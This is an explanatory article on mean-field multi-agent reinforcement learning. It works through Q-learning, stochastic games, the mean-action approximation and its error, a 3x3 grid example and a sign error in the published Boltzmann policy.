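# Mean-field multi-agent reinforcement learning: replacing many agents by their average action

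## Why learning becomes hard when there are many agents

Mean-field multi-agent reinforcement learning trains large numbers of software agents that share an environment and affect one another's results. Each agent learns to respond to the average action of the agents around it instead of tracking each one separately. Yang, Luo and colleagues introduced the method in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their examples of where it might help all involve hundreds of agents or more: trading agents in stock markets, bidding agents in online advertising and computer-controlled characters in online games. Earlier methods struggled with so many agents because the number of possible combinations of actions multiplies with each agent added, and because each agent has to learn while the other learners keep changing its surroundings.

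### Learning alone

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, $s$, and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward $r$. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the action might be a direction of travel. The reward might be a positive number on arrival and a small negative number for every step on the way.

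A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

Q-learning, one of the most popular algorithms for finding such a policy, works through a Q-function. The value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. When states and actions are few, the Q-function is simply a table with one entry for each pair. After every step the agent corrects a single entry:

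$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The bracket contains a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. Suppose the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is then $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, and the entry rises from 2 to 2.17. Once the table is accurate, the agent only needs to pick the action with the highest entry in each state. Until then, it must explore by sometimes trying actions that look inferior, because it updates an entry only when it tries that action in that state.

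With finitely many states and actions and a suitable learning rate, the table converges to the correct values with probability one (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). This guarantee requires a stationary environment, in which the rules that produce rewards and next states stay the same over time, so an action in a given state has the same expected reward whenever the agent tries it (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*). If those rules change, the agent's past experience becomes a poor guide to how it should act now.

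### Learning in company

The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley described in 1953. All $N$ agents act at the same time, and their actions form the joint action $\boldsymbol{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$. The reward of each agent $j$, $r^j(s, \boldsymbol{a})$, and the probabilities of the next state both depend on the joint action. The value of an agent's own action therefore depends on what the others do, so its Q-function, $Q^j(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$, must include every agent's action.

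Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, illustrate the change with two cars at an intersection. Each car can rush or yield. Rushing pays best if the other car yields, but if both rush they crash. Neither car has a best action until something settles what the other will do, so the notion of an optimal policy no longer suffices. The usual replacement is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. In symbols, a joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}_*$ is an equilibrium if, for every agent $j$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi^j$,

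$$v^j(s;\, \pi^j_*, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-j}_*) \;\ge\; v^j(s;\, \pi^j, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-j}_*),$$

where $v^j$ is agent $j$'s expected discounted reward and $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-j}_*$ stands for the equilibrium policies of all the others. The intersection has two such equilibria without randomizing, one for each car that might go first. A discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one equilibrium, but nothing ensures that it has only one.

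The more visible obstacle is the number of joint actions, which is $D^N$ when each of $N$ agents has $D$ actions. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625. Trying each of the ten agents' joint actions once in a single state, at one per second, would take 113 days. A table with an entry for every joint action in every state has as many entries as the number of states times $D^N$ (Carmona and Laurière, 2026, *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*), and each agent with its own rewards needs a separate table. A neural network can replace the table to save memory, but the agents must still gather enough experience of different joint actions to learn which are good.

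An agent could avoid the large table by ignoring the others and keeping entries only for its own actions. But the other agents then become part of its environment, which is no longer stationary because they are learning too. Suppose one of the cars has learned to rush because the other usually yielded. When the second car begins to rush as well, the first car's high entry for rushing becomes wrong. The first car then learns to yield, which makes the second car's entries wrong in turn. Exploration makes learning harder still, since a car that has settled on yielding will still rush now and then to see what happens. Yang and Wang point out that an agent cannot tell whether a change in its reward came from its own action or from another agent's exploration.

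Modern methods make this worse by using a replay buffer, a store of past steps that a learner samples repeatedly to stabilise its training. When several agents are learning, much of the buffer records how they behaved before their policies changed. Yang and Wang note that such samples can quickly become outdated.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses a small game to argue that learning signals also weaken as the group grows. Each of $N$ agents chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss, and they are rewarded only if they all choose the same action. That happens in $2 \times 0.5^N$ of the trials, or one in 512 with ten agents. An agent that adjusts its policy from the reward of single trials learns nothing from the other 511, and one agent's good choice goes unrewarded whenever any other agent chooses differently.

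### What was available before 2018

The simplest response to a shifting environment is independent Q-learning, in which each agent runs the single-agent update and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Tan tested this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993) with hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Hunters that learned independently caught prey much faster than hunters that moved at random. They did less well in a joint task, where a capture needed two hunters on or next to the prey's cell. Hunters that could also sense their partner learned this task more slowly at first, but eventually reached a level of performance that independent hunters could not. However, Tan observed that the number of states a hunter must distinguish can grow exponentially with the number of agents it senses, which is the problem independent learning was supposed to avoid.

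Independent learning sometimes works surprisingly well, according to Yang and Wang. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) later presented simple independent learning rules with a proof that they converge in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But independent Q-learning lacks a general guarantee, and it cannot represent that the right action depends on what the other agents are doing.

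Nash Q-learning goes to the other extreme and treats the game as a game at every step. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give each learner Q-functions over joint actions. In any one state, the current Q-values of all the agents form a stage game: a payoff table in which every joint action has a value for every agent. The algorithm alternates between two operations. It solves the stage game of the next state for a Nash equilibrium, and then it uses the equilibrium value where ordinary Q-learning would use the maximum:

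$$Q^j(s,\boldsymbol{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^j(s,\boldsymbol{a}) + \alpha\,\big[\,r^j + \gamma\, v^j_{\text{Nash}}(s')\,\big]$$

This addresses the shifting environment in a principled way, because the update assumes that the other agents will also play sensibly. But to set up the stage game, a learner needs Q-values for all the agents, so it must observe their rewards as well as their actions, and each Q-function has the full $D^N$ entries per state. The learner must also repeatedly find an equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard even with two players, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every game.

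The convergence proof also restricts the stage games that may arise during learning, and Hu and Wellman found that both of their test games, two-player games on a grid, violated these restrictions. Learning always converged in the game with one equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Several equilibria cause trouble because agents may choose different ones. At the intersection, if each car solves the game correctly but settles on the equilibrium in which it goes first, both rush and they crash. Yang and colleagues judged that such methods could handle only a handful of agents.

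By 2017, a popular compromise was to let agents use more information during training than they would have afterwards. It builds on actor-critic methods, which split a learner into an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic is a Q-function, whose estimates guide the actor's updates. Since only the actor is needed after training, the critic can use information that the agent will not have when it acts. In MADDPG, the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues, each agent has an actor that receives only the agent's own observations and a critic that receives all the agents' actions, together with information about the state. This addresses non-stationarity because, given the state and the joint action, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on the agents' policies, so they stay fixed as those policies change.

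The gain could be large. In one of their tasks, a "speaker" agent sees the colour of a target landmark, and a "listener" agent that does not see this colour has to go to the landmark. The listener reached the target 84.0% of the time with MADDPG and 24.8% of the time with independently trained deep Q-learners. Lowe and colleagues observed that listeners trained by the older methods learned to ignore the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks.

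That task has two agents, and the critic has more to process with each one added. Lowe and colleagues listed as a drawback that the critic's input grows linearly with the number of agents, whereas Yang and colleagues write that it grows exponentially. They differ mostly in what they count. Each further agent adds one action to the list the critic receives, so the list grows linearly, but the number of different lists the critic may have to tell apart is $D^N$. Yang and colleagues considered noise an even more serious problem, because the exploratory actions of all the other agents add up to so much of it that the critic can no longer learn from its data. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), MADDPG has since fallen out of wide use because newer methods often perform better, but many of them kept the central critic.

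Lowe and colleagues suggested a remedy, a critic that considers only the agents in a certain neighbourhood, and left it for future work. This would shorten the list of agents to consider, but the list would still be long for an agent with many neighbours. The critic still needs a description of the other agents that stays the same size however many there are.

### One particle in an average field

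Physicists had such a description for magnets and other bodies made of very many interacting particles. Neighbouring particles in a magnet push on each other, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination of their states. Mean-field theory follows one particle and replaces the separate, fluctuating pushes of its neighbours with their average, the mean field, which leaves two interacting things instead of thousands. Because the field is the average effect of particles just like the one under study, the calculation has to find a field that makes a typical particle behave, on average, in the way that produces that field. Carmona and Laurière trace the idea to the study of large systems of identical particles with symmetric interactions, and those conditions also indicate when to trust it. Deviations from the average largely cancel when a particle has many similar neighbours and none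 matters much individually, but they may not when it has only a few neighbours or one outweighs the rest.

Yang and colleagues brought the approximation to multi-agent Q-learning in a paper for the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. In their version, an agent replaces the particle, and the mean action, which is the average of its neighbours' actions, replaces the field. Economists and mathematicians already had a related theory, mean-field games, but used it mainly for planning with a known model. The agents of Yang and colleagues know neither the dynamics of their environment nor each other's reward functions, so they have to learn from experience. Carmona and Laurière have since used the name "mean field reinforcement learning" in a different sense, mainly for problems in which a central planner learns one common policy for an entire population.

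## From many neighbours to one average action

A learning agent chooses its actions using its Q-function, so Yang and colleagues apply the mean-field approximation there, in two steps. They first assume that an agent's Q-function is an average of terms that each involve a single neighbour. They then replace the neighbours' separate actions in those terms with one average action. Their error analysis covers only the second step. When actions are discrete, however, that step need not cause any error, and the real restriction is the assumption made in the first step.

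### One term for each neighbour

The neighbourhood of agent $j$, written $\mathcal{N}(j)$, is the set of agents whose actions its Q-function takes into account. Its size, $N^j$, depends on the application: it may contain four adjacent agents on a grid or the whole of the remaining population. With a small $q$ for a term that involves only one neighbour, and with the neighbours numbered $k_1, k_2$ and so on, the pairwise factorization is

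$$Q^j(s,\boldsymbol{a}) = \frac{q^j(s,a^j,a^{k_1}) + q^j(s,a^j,a^{k_2}) + \dots}{N^j}.$$

Suppose the car at the intersection now has four neighbours, each of which rushes or yields. Rushing is worth 6 against a neighbour that yields and −2 against one that rushes, while yielding is worth 5 in either case. If one neighbour rushes and three yield, rushing is worth $(6+6+6-2)/4 = 4$, which is less than 5, so the car should yield. These four pairwise values are enough to evaluate either action for any combination of the neighbours' actions in this state, whereas a full table over the actions of all five cars would need 32 values.

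The pairwise term may depend in any way on the state and on the agent's own action, but the factorization excludes joint effects of several neighbours. In the example, each neighbour that rushes lowers the value of rushing by 2 points, whether it is the first or the fourth. No choice of pairwise values can describe an intersection that jams only when at least two neighbours rush.

*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, concedes that considering only pairwise interactions "may appear rather limited". It repeats Yang and colleagues' reply that agents outside each other's neighbourhoods still interact indirectly, because each affects its own neighbours, which then affect theirs. This answers the worry that influence cannot travel far, but it does not help with the jam, where two direct neighbours together have an effect that neither has alone.

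Pairwise rewards do not guarantee a pairwise Q-function either, because the Q-function also counts the value of the next state, which depends on the joint action. Suppose each rushing neighbour lowers the car's immediate reward by a fixed amount, and two of them together cause a jam that lasts into the next time step. The reward then splits into pairwise terms, but the Q-function does not. The assumption is easiest to check in games with no changing state, where the Q-function can be the expected reward. The 2018 paper includes one such test, the Ising model of magnetism, where the factorization holds exactly because the reward is a sum over pairs of neighbours.

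### A mean and a deviation

To average actions, one has to write them as numbers. Yang and colleagues use one-hot actions, which are vectors with a 1 in the place of the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. With two actions, rushing is $(1,0)$ and yielding is $(0,1)$. The mean action of agent $j$'s neighbours is the average of these vectors:

$$\bar{a}^j = \frac{1}{N^j}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}(j)} a^k$$

Each component of the mean action is the share of neighbours taking the corresponding action. If one of four neighbouring cars rushes, the mean action is $(0.25, 0.75)$. No single car can take this action, but it describes the four cars together.

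Every neighbour's action is then the mean action plus a deviation, $a^k = \bar{a}^j + \delta^k$. The car that rushes has the deviation $(0.75, -0.75)$, and each of the three that yield has $(-0.25, 0.25)$. The deviations sum to zero because they are measured from the mean.

The next step is a Taylor expansion, which expresses a function near a point through its value, slope and curvature. Leaving out the state and the agent's own action, which stay fixed throughout, the expansion of one pairwise term around the mean action is

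$$q(a^k) = q(\bar{a}) + \nabla q(\bar{a})\cdot\delta^k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^k\cdot\nabla^2 q(\tilde{a}^k)\,\delta^k.$$

Here $\nabla q$ is the gradient, which collects the slopes in each direction, and $\nabla^2 q$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. The point $\tilde{a}^k$ lies somewhere between the mean action and the neighbour's actual action, and with this choice of point the equation is exact. Averaging it over the $N$ neighbours gives

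$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k q(a^k) = q(\bar{a}) + \nabla q(\bar{a})\cdot\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\delta^k\Big] + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_k R^k,$$

where $R^k = \delta^k\cdot\nabla^2 q(\tilde{a}^k)\,\delta^k$ is the second-order remainder of neighbour $k$. The gradient is the same for every neighbour, so it comes out of the sum, and the bracket is zero because the deviations sum to zero. The first-order term therefore vanishes without any approximation. Yang and colleagues then drop the remainders, which leaves

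$$Q^j(s,\boldsymbol{a}) \approx Q^j(s,a^j,\bar{a}^j).$$

The agent now faces one virtual "mean agent" instead of many neighbours, so the size of the Q-function's inputs doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) uses the same factorization and expansion to coordinate a team of simulated robots.

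In the example, the values 6 and −2 belong to the two possible actions, but a Taylor expansion requires a smooth function that is also defined between them. One function that fits is $q(a) = 6 - 8a_1^2$, where $a_1$ is the first component of the action. It gives 6 for yielding and −2 for rushing. At the mean action, its value is 5.5 and its slope in the direction of $a_1$ is −4.

| | Value at the mean action | First-order term | Second-order term | Total |
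|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour that rushes | 5.5 | −3 | −4.5 | −2 |
| Each neighbour that yields | 5.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Average over all four | 5.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 4 |

The first-order terms cancel, but the second-order terms do not. Dropping them raises the estimated value of rushing from 4 to 5.5. Yielding is worth 5, so the car would rush when it should yield.

### Do the remainders cancel?

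Yang and colleagues defend omitting the remainders by bounding them. They assume that $q$ is $M$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved. The curvature in any direction then lies between $-M$ and $M$, so a remainder is at most $M$ times the squared length of the deviation in magnitude. The squared distance between a one-hot action and a mean action is at most 2, so each remainder lies in $[-2M, 2M]$. (The proof in their appendix writes the length where it needs the squared length, but the bound still holds.) They conclude that the remainder behaves like a small fluctuation near zero, and that with similar agents in a local neighbourhood the remainders "tend to cancel each other".

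The bound is correct, but it does not support that conclusion. An interval symmetric around zero limits the size of the remainders, but they could still all have the same sign. The limit can also be large. In the example, $M$ is 16, so after halving and averaging, the bound allows an error of up to 16 in a quantity that only ranges from −2 to 6. The four remainders are −9, −1, −1 and −1, so none of them offsets another.

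A quadratic $q$ shows what the error consists of, because its Hessian $H$ is the same everywhere. The average remainder term, including the factor of one half, is then

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_k \delta^k\cdot H\,\delta^k = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(HC), \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \delta^k(\delta^k)^{\top}.$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because $\delta\cdot H\delta$ equals the trace of $H\delta\delta^{\top}$, we can take the fixed matrix $H$ out of the sum. The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the neighbours' actions and measures how much they differ from one another. The error is therefore half the trace of $HC$, the product of the curvature matrix and this covariance. It is zero when all neighbours take the same action.

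For one-hot actions, $C$ depends only on the mean action. Its diagonal entries are $\bar{a}_i(1-\bar{a}_i)$ and its other entries are $-\bar{a}_i\bar{a}_l$. With one car in four rushing, the diagonal entries are 0.1875, and half the trace is $\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-16)\times 0.1875 = -1.5$, as in the table. It is also −1.5 with 1,000 cars in 4,000 rushing, because the mean action is the same.

More neighbours can make the error slightly larger. If each neighbour rushes independently with probability 0.25, the expected error is $-1.5\,(1-1/N)$. This is zero for a single neighbour, because that neighbour's action is the mean action, but −1.125 for four neighbours and −1.485 for a hundred.

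The remainder depends on how alike the neighbours are, and adding more neighbours does not make them more alike. It does reduce the random variation of the mean action. The standard deviation of the share that rushes is about 0.22 with four independent neighbours and about 0.02 with 400.

Remainders can cancel if $q$ curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. If $q$ is quadratic and there are only two actions, they cannot cancel, because all the deviations lie along one line and every remainder has the same sign. With three or more actions, or a function whose curvature changes sign, some cancellation is possible, depending on the shape of $q$ and the mean action. Similarity between agents does not ensure cancellation, since agents with identical policies still take different actions if the policies are random.

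### Why the averaging step is exact for discrete actions

The error of 1.5 came from the curve $6 - 8a_1^2$, but the problem doesn't require a curve. Each neighbour either rushes or yields, never a mixture of the two, so the pairwise term has only two meaningful values, and we can choose any values between them.

A straight line is the convenient choice. If there are $D$ actions and the pairwise term has the value $q_i$ when the neighbour takes action $i$, define for any vector of shares $x$

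$$\tilde{q}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} q_i\,x_i.$$

At a one-hot action all but one of the $x_i$ are zero, so $\tilde{q}$ returns exactly the original value. This construction works for every function of one discrete action, however irregular its values are. Averaging over the neighbours then gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k q(a^k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_i q_i\,a_i^k = \sum_i q_i\,\bar{a}_i = \tilde{q}(\bar{a}).$$

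The result has no remainder and requires neither smoothness nor many neighbours. In the example, $\tilde{q}(\bar{a}) = -2\times 0.25 + 6\times 0.75 = 4$, which is the true value. The equation amounts to little more than averaging four numbers by counting how many times each value occurs.

Yang and colleagues mention in passing that linear functions meet their smoothness condition. But any function of a discrete action can be written as a linear function of the action's one-hot encoding, so the Taylor expansion and its bound are unnecessary, and the derivation's only real assumption is the pairwise factorization.

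He, Doshi and Banerjee (2021) reached a similar view in *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. They separated the pairwise step from the averaging step and argued that the pairwise step could be a source of significant error. They noted that the original paper treated the averaging error as insignificant for smooth Q-functions and similar agents.

An agent using mean-field Q-learning learns $Q^j(s,a^j,\bar{a}^j)$ directly, without learning the pairwise terms, so it does not have to pick the straight line by hand. It learns by comparing the function's output at the observed mean action with the reward that followed and the estimated value of the next state. If the factorization holds, the data for one neighbour in four rushing will centre on 4, and the agent will learn 4. The curve's value of 5.5 would arise only if someone fitted a function to single neighbours and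 then evaluated it at an average.

With continuous actions, by contrast, the Taylor remainder is a real error. Suppose the neighbours choose speeds, and the danger they pose rises with the square of the speed. Two cars at 20 and 60 kilometres an hour have the same average speed as two cars at 40, but they pose more danger because their average squared speed is 2,000 instead of 1,600. Cars can also drive at the speeds in between, so we can't replace the curve between two speeds with a straight line. Dividing the speeds into bands and recording the share of cars in each band avoids the Taylor remainder, but it treats all speeds within a band as equal.

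### More than a sum of pairs

If the factorization holds, the Q-function must be linear in the mean action. A mean action of $(1,0)$ means that all neighbours rush, and $(0,1)$ means that all of them yield. A simple test is therefore whether the Q-value when half the neighbours rush and half yield is exactly halfway between the Q-values in those two cases.

Many situations fail this test, including the intersection that jams when two or more of the four neighbours rush. If rushing is worth 6 without a jam and −2 with one, its value is 6, 6, −2, −2 and −2 as the number of rushing neighbours goes from zero to four. An average of pairwise terms cannot reproduce these values. With no neighbour rushing, the average is 6 only if the term for a yielding neighbour is 6. With one rushing, it stays at 6 only if the term for a rushing neighbour is also 6. Rushing would then be worth 6 in all five cases,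 even when there is a jam. The best straight-line fit, with the five cases weighted equally, gives 6, 3.6, 1.2, −1.2 and −3.6. With one neighbour rushing, a car that relied on this line would yield for 5 when it could have rushed for 6.

However, Yang and colleagues implement the Q-function as a neural network that takes the mean action as an input, so the learned function does not have to be a straight line. It can learn a high value for shares up to 0.25 and a low value from 0.5 upwards, which is enough to represent the jam. The algorithm can therefore represent functions that its derivation rules out.

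*Janossy Pooling* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018) makes this difference precise for neural networks that process unordered collections. It compares functions built by averaging over single elements, pairs, triples and so on, and proves that each larger group size can express everything the smaller one can, as well as some functions that the smaller one cannot. The proof uses a product. For two neighbours, the product of their actions is 1 only if both rush, and no sum of separate terms for the two neighbours equals it. The pairwise factorization counts as an average over single elements here, because each term contains one neighbour besides the agent itself. The paper also shows that when a second network processes the average, that network has to learn any joint effects. In mean-field Q-learning, the second network is the Q-network.

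They warned that the job is often too hard in practice, because adding up the elements mixes their features and the second network must learn to undo the mixing. This objection is weaker for one-hot actions, because each component of the mean action is the share of neighbours taking one action, so there is nothing to unmix. But the network still needs experience of varied mean actions, and in large populations it may not get much. With 1,000 independent neighbours that each rush with probability 0.25, the share that rushes has a standard deviation of only 0.014. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over such a narrow range, so the pairwise assumption is fairly harmless while the neighbours' policies stay fixed. As the neighbours learn, though, the range shifts, and what the network learned earlier may no longer hold.

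The experiments are consistent with this reading. In the road-sharing task of Yang and colleagues, the reward is not a sum of pairwise terms, because it rises and then falls with the total number of vehicles, but their mean-field methods still learned the task. In a simulated organization studied by He and colleagues, mean-field learners reached the optimal policy when every agent had all the others as neighbours, but fell short when the organization consisted of several smaller, connected neighbourhoods.

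### When the average is enough

If the network can learn any function of the mean action, the method strictly needs only a weaker property than the pairwise factorization. He and colleagues call this property action anonymity, meaning that rewards and changes of state depend on how many agents take each action, not on which agents take it. The jam has this property because any two rushing neighbours cause it. Every game that satisfies the pairwise factorization also has it, at least within the neighbourhood, because the formula uses the same function $q^j$ for every neighbour. If each neighbour had its own pairwise function, the average would depend on who took which action, so the mean action would no longer determine it.

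If action anonymity holds and all agents have the same set of actions, the only relevant information in the joint action is how many agents take each action. He et al. call the list of these counts a configuration. If two of four agents take the first of three actions and two take the second, the configuration is $(2,2,0)$, and reordering the agents doesn't change it. A more general theorem appears in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022). If an unordered collection has elements from a countable set and a limit on its size, any function of it can be written as a function of a sum with one term per element. When the terms are one-hot actions, the sum is the configuration.

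The mean action is the configuration divided by the number of neighbours, so it contains the same information as the configuration if that number is fixed, and less if it varies. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows that an average preserves the proportions of the elements in a collection but not their number. One rushing car in four and 25 in 100 both give $(0.25, 0.75)$, although the second case may well cause a jam that the first does not. Giving the network the number of neighbours as a further input restores the lost information.

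Anonymity fails when one neighbour matters more than another. Suppose one of the four neighbours is a truck and the others are cars. When exactly one neighbour rushes, rushing is worth 5.5 to the agent if that neighbour is a car and −0.5 if it is the truck, while yielding is worth 5 either way. The mean action is the same in both cases. If each neighbour is equally likely to be the one rushing, the agent learns that rushing is worth 4 on average, so it always yields and gets 5. An agent that could tell the truck from the cars would rush in three cases out of four and get 5.375 on average. More training does not close this gap, because the mean action does not show which neighbour is rushing.

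Agents therefore have to be interchangeable in their effects, but it is less clear how similar they must be in other ways. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) holds that a single average is valid only if all agents have similar objectives and abilities. It proposes a separate mean action for each type of agent and bounds the remaining error. Differences in ability plainly matter, as with the truck. Differences in objectives matter less directly, since a car that rushes blocks the road in the same way whatever its reason for rushing. But they make it harder to predict what the neighbours will do next, which the agent must do to estimate the value of the next state.

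The mean action also requires every neighbour to act at every time step. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, points out that in traffic networks or computing clusters some agents act while others wait or are still in transit, and those that do not act have no action to average. Using an agent's most recent action instead introduces a bias that does not disappear as the population grows. Counting "no action" as another action would make the average well defined, but it would not distinguish cars waiting at an intersection from cars already halfway across it, which a driver needs to do when deciding whether to rush.

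## A 3×3 grid: the Boltzmann policy and the learning loop step by step

The mean action describes what an agent's neighbours are doing, but the agent still has to learn what its own actions are worth in that situation and needs a rule for choosing among them. Yang and colleagues illustrate both with a game in which nine agents on a 3×3 grid have to agree on a direction. The game is small enough to follow by hand, and their full algorithms, MF-Q and MF-AC, use much the same loop with neural networks instead of tables.

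### A table with ten entries

At each time step, every agent chooses up or down. Its neighbours are the agents above, below, left and right of it, and the grid wraps around, so the top row borders the bottom row. An agent earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its neighbours choose the same direction as it does. Nothing carries over from one step to the next, so the game has no state, and the value of an action is its expected reward. The pairwise factorization holds exactly, with a term of 2 for each neighbour that agrees and −2 for each that disagrees. If three agree, the average is $(2+2+2-2)/4 = 1$, which equals the reward for three matching neighbours.

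With two actions, a single number describes the mean action: the share of neighbours that choose up. This share can take five values, so each agent's Q-function is a table with ten entries. After enough learning, it looks like this:

| Share of neighbours choosing up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of up | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of down | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

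The agents don't know these values at the start. They learn them with an update that differs from ordinary Q-learning in two places, the mean action in the entry and the value $v^j$ of the next state:

$$Q^j(s,a^j,\bar{a}^j) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^j(s,a^j,\bar{a}^j) + \alpha\,\big[\,r^j + \gamma\, v^j(s')\,\big]$$

On the grid there is no next state to value, so the update only moves the entry towards the reward. Yang and colleagues follow one agent at a step in which it and all four of its neighbours choose down. The old entry is 0.82, the reward is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.1, so the new entry is

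$$0.82 + 0.1 \times (2.0 - 0.82) = 0.938,$$

which they print as 0.93. They also label it as the value of going up, and that must be a slip. No neighbour chose up, so an agent going up would have earned −2, and the entry would have fallen to 0.538. The arrow in the label should point down. This also fits the end of their example, where going down is worth 2.0.

Each such reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap. An entry that starts at zero reaches 0.82 after five rewards and comes within 0.01 of its final value after 51. The other nine entries don't change, so an agent whose neighbours settle early on choosing down learns little about what to do when most of them choose up.

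### From values to probabilities

Because the agents have to explore while they learn, Yang and colleagues use a Boltzmann policy, which picks each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value:

$$\pi^j(a^j \mid s,\bar{a}^j) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^j(s,a^j,\bar{a}^j)/T\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(Q^j(s,b,\bar{a}^j)/T\big)}$$

The sum runs over all the agent's actions $b$ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is.

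If one of an agent's four neighbours goes up, the finished table gives down a value of 1 and up a value of −1. At a temperature of 1, the two exponentials are $e^{1} = 2.718$ and $e^{-1} = 0.368$, so the agent goes down with probability $2.718/3.086 = 0.88$. At a temperature of 10, they are 1.105 and 0.905, and the probability falls to 0.55. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy is practically greedy, and the agent goes up about twice in a billion steps.

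The probabilities depend only on the difference between the Q-values divided by the temperature. If all rewards were ten times as large, a temperature of 10 would give the same probability of 0.88 that a temperature of 1 gives now. Whether a temperature is high or low therefore depends on the size of the rewards in the game.

A low temperature is risky early in training. If the agent whose entry for down has just risen to 0.938 still has its starting value of zero for up, it would try up only about once in 12,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1. That does no harm here because up is worse, but if up had been better, the agent would hardly ever have found out.

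Training usually begins with a lot of randomness, which is then reduced. In their Ising experiment, Yang and colleagues repeatedly multiply the temperature by a decay factor. In their battle games, they lower an exploration rate linearly from 1.0 to 0.05 over 2,000 rounds of training. For the Q-learners in the road-sharing task, they mostly use a simpler rule called ε-greedy: an agent picks a random action in a fraction ε of steps and otherwise takes the action that looks best.

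### The sign in the exponent

Unlike the formula above, the one published by Yang and colleagues has a minus sign, $\exp(-\beta Q)$. Because Q is an expected reward, the published formula, taken literally, favours the worst action. With $\beta = 1$ and one neighbour in four going up, the agent would go up with probability 0.88 and usually lose a point.

The minus sign cannot be intended, because the paper's convergence proof assumes that the Boltzmann policy becomes greedy with respect to the Q-function as the temperature falls to zero. With the minus sign, the policy would instead become certain to pick the action with the lowest value. The sign probably comes from physics, where the probability of a state is proportional to $\exp(-E/T)$, so low-energy states are the most likely. In the paper's version of the Ising model, the energy $E$ is the negative of the total reward, so the two minus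 signs cancel, but a Q-function already measures reward and needs no minus sign.

Some later papers copy the formula and others correct it. Subramanian and colleagues repeat the minus sign when they summarize the method but write $\exp(\beta Q)$ for their own policy. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2025) uses the plus sign even when describing the original. *Hypernetwork-Based Approach for Optimal Composition Design in Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) still has the minus sign.

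The symbol β is also confusing because its meaning varies. Park and colleagues call it a temperature. Yang and colleagues call it a temperature in one place and an exploration rate in another, and treat it as $1/T$ in a proof. The usual meaning is $1/T$, so a "low β" means a high temperature. MushroomRL, a general reinforcement learning library, also uses this meaning in *Source code for mushroom_rl.policy.td_policy*.

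Working code needs the correct sign in the Boltzmann policy, or the agents would favor actions with low Q-values. Yang and colleagues released a program with a table-based MF-Q for the Ising model and both algorithms for battle games. *Pytorch Version for Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by a programmer known as deligentfool, reimplements both algorithms for the battle game in PyTorch, a common neural network library, and computes the probabilities from $Q/T$ with a positive sign.

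However, its MF-Q agents then take the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. Dividing all Q-values by the same temperature does not change their order, so the temperature does not affect which action these agents take. The lines that would draw a random action are disabled in the file, and deligentfool recommends enabling them if training fails to converge.

### Who moves first?

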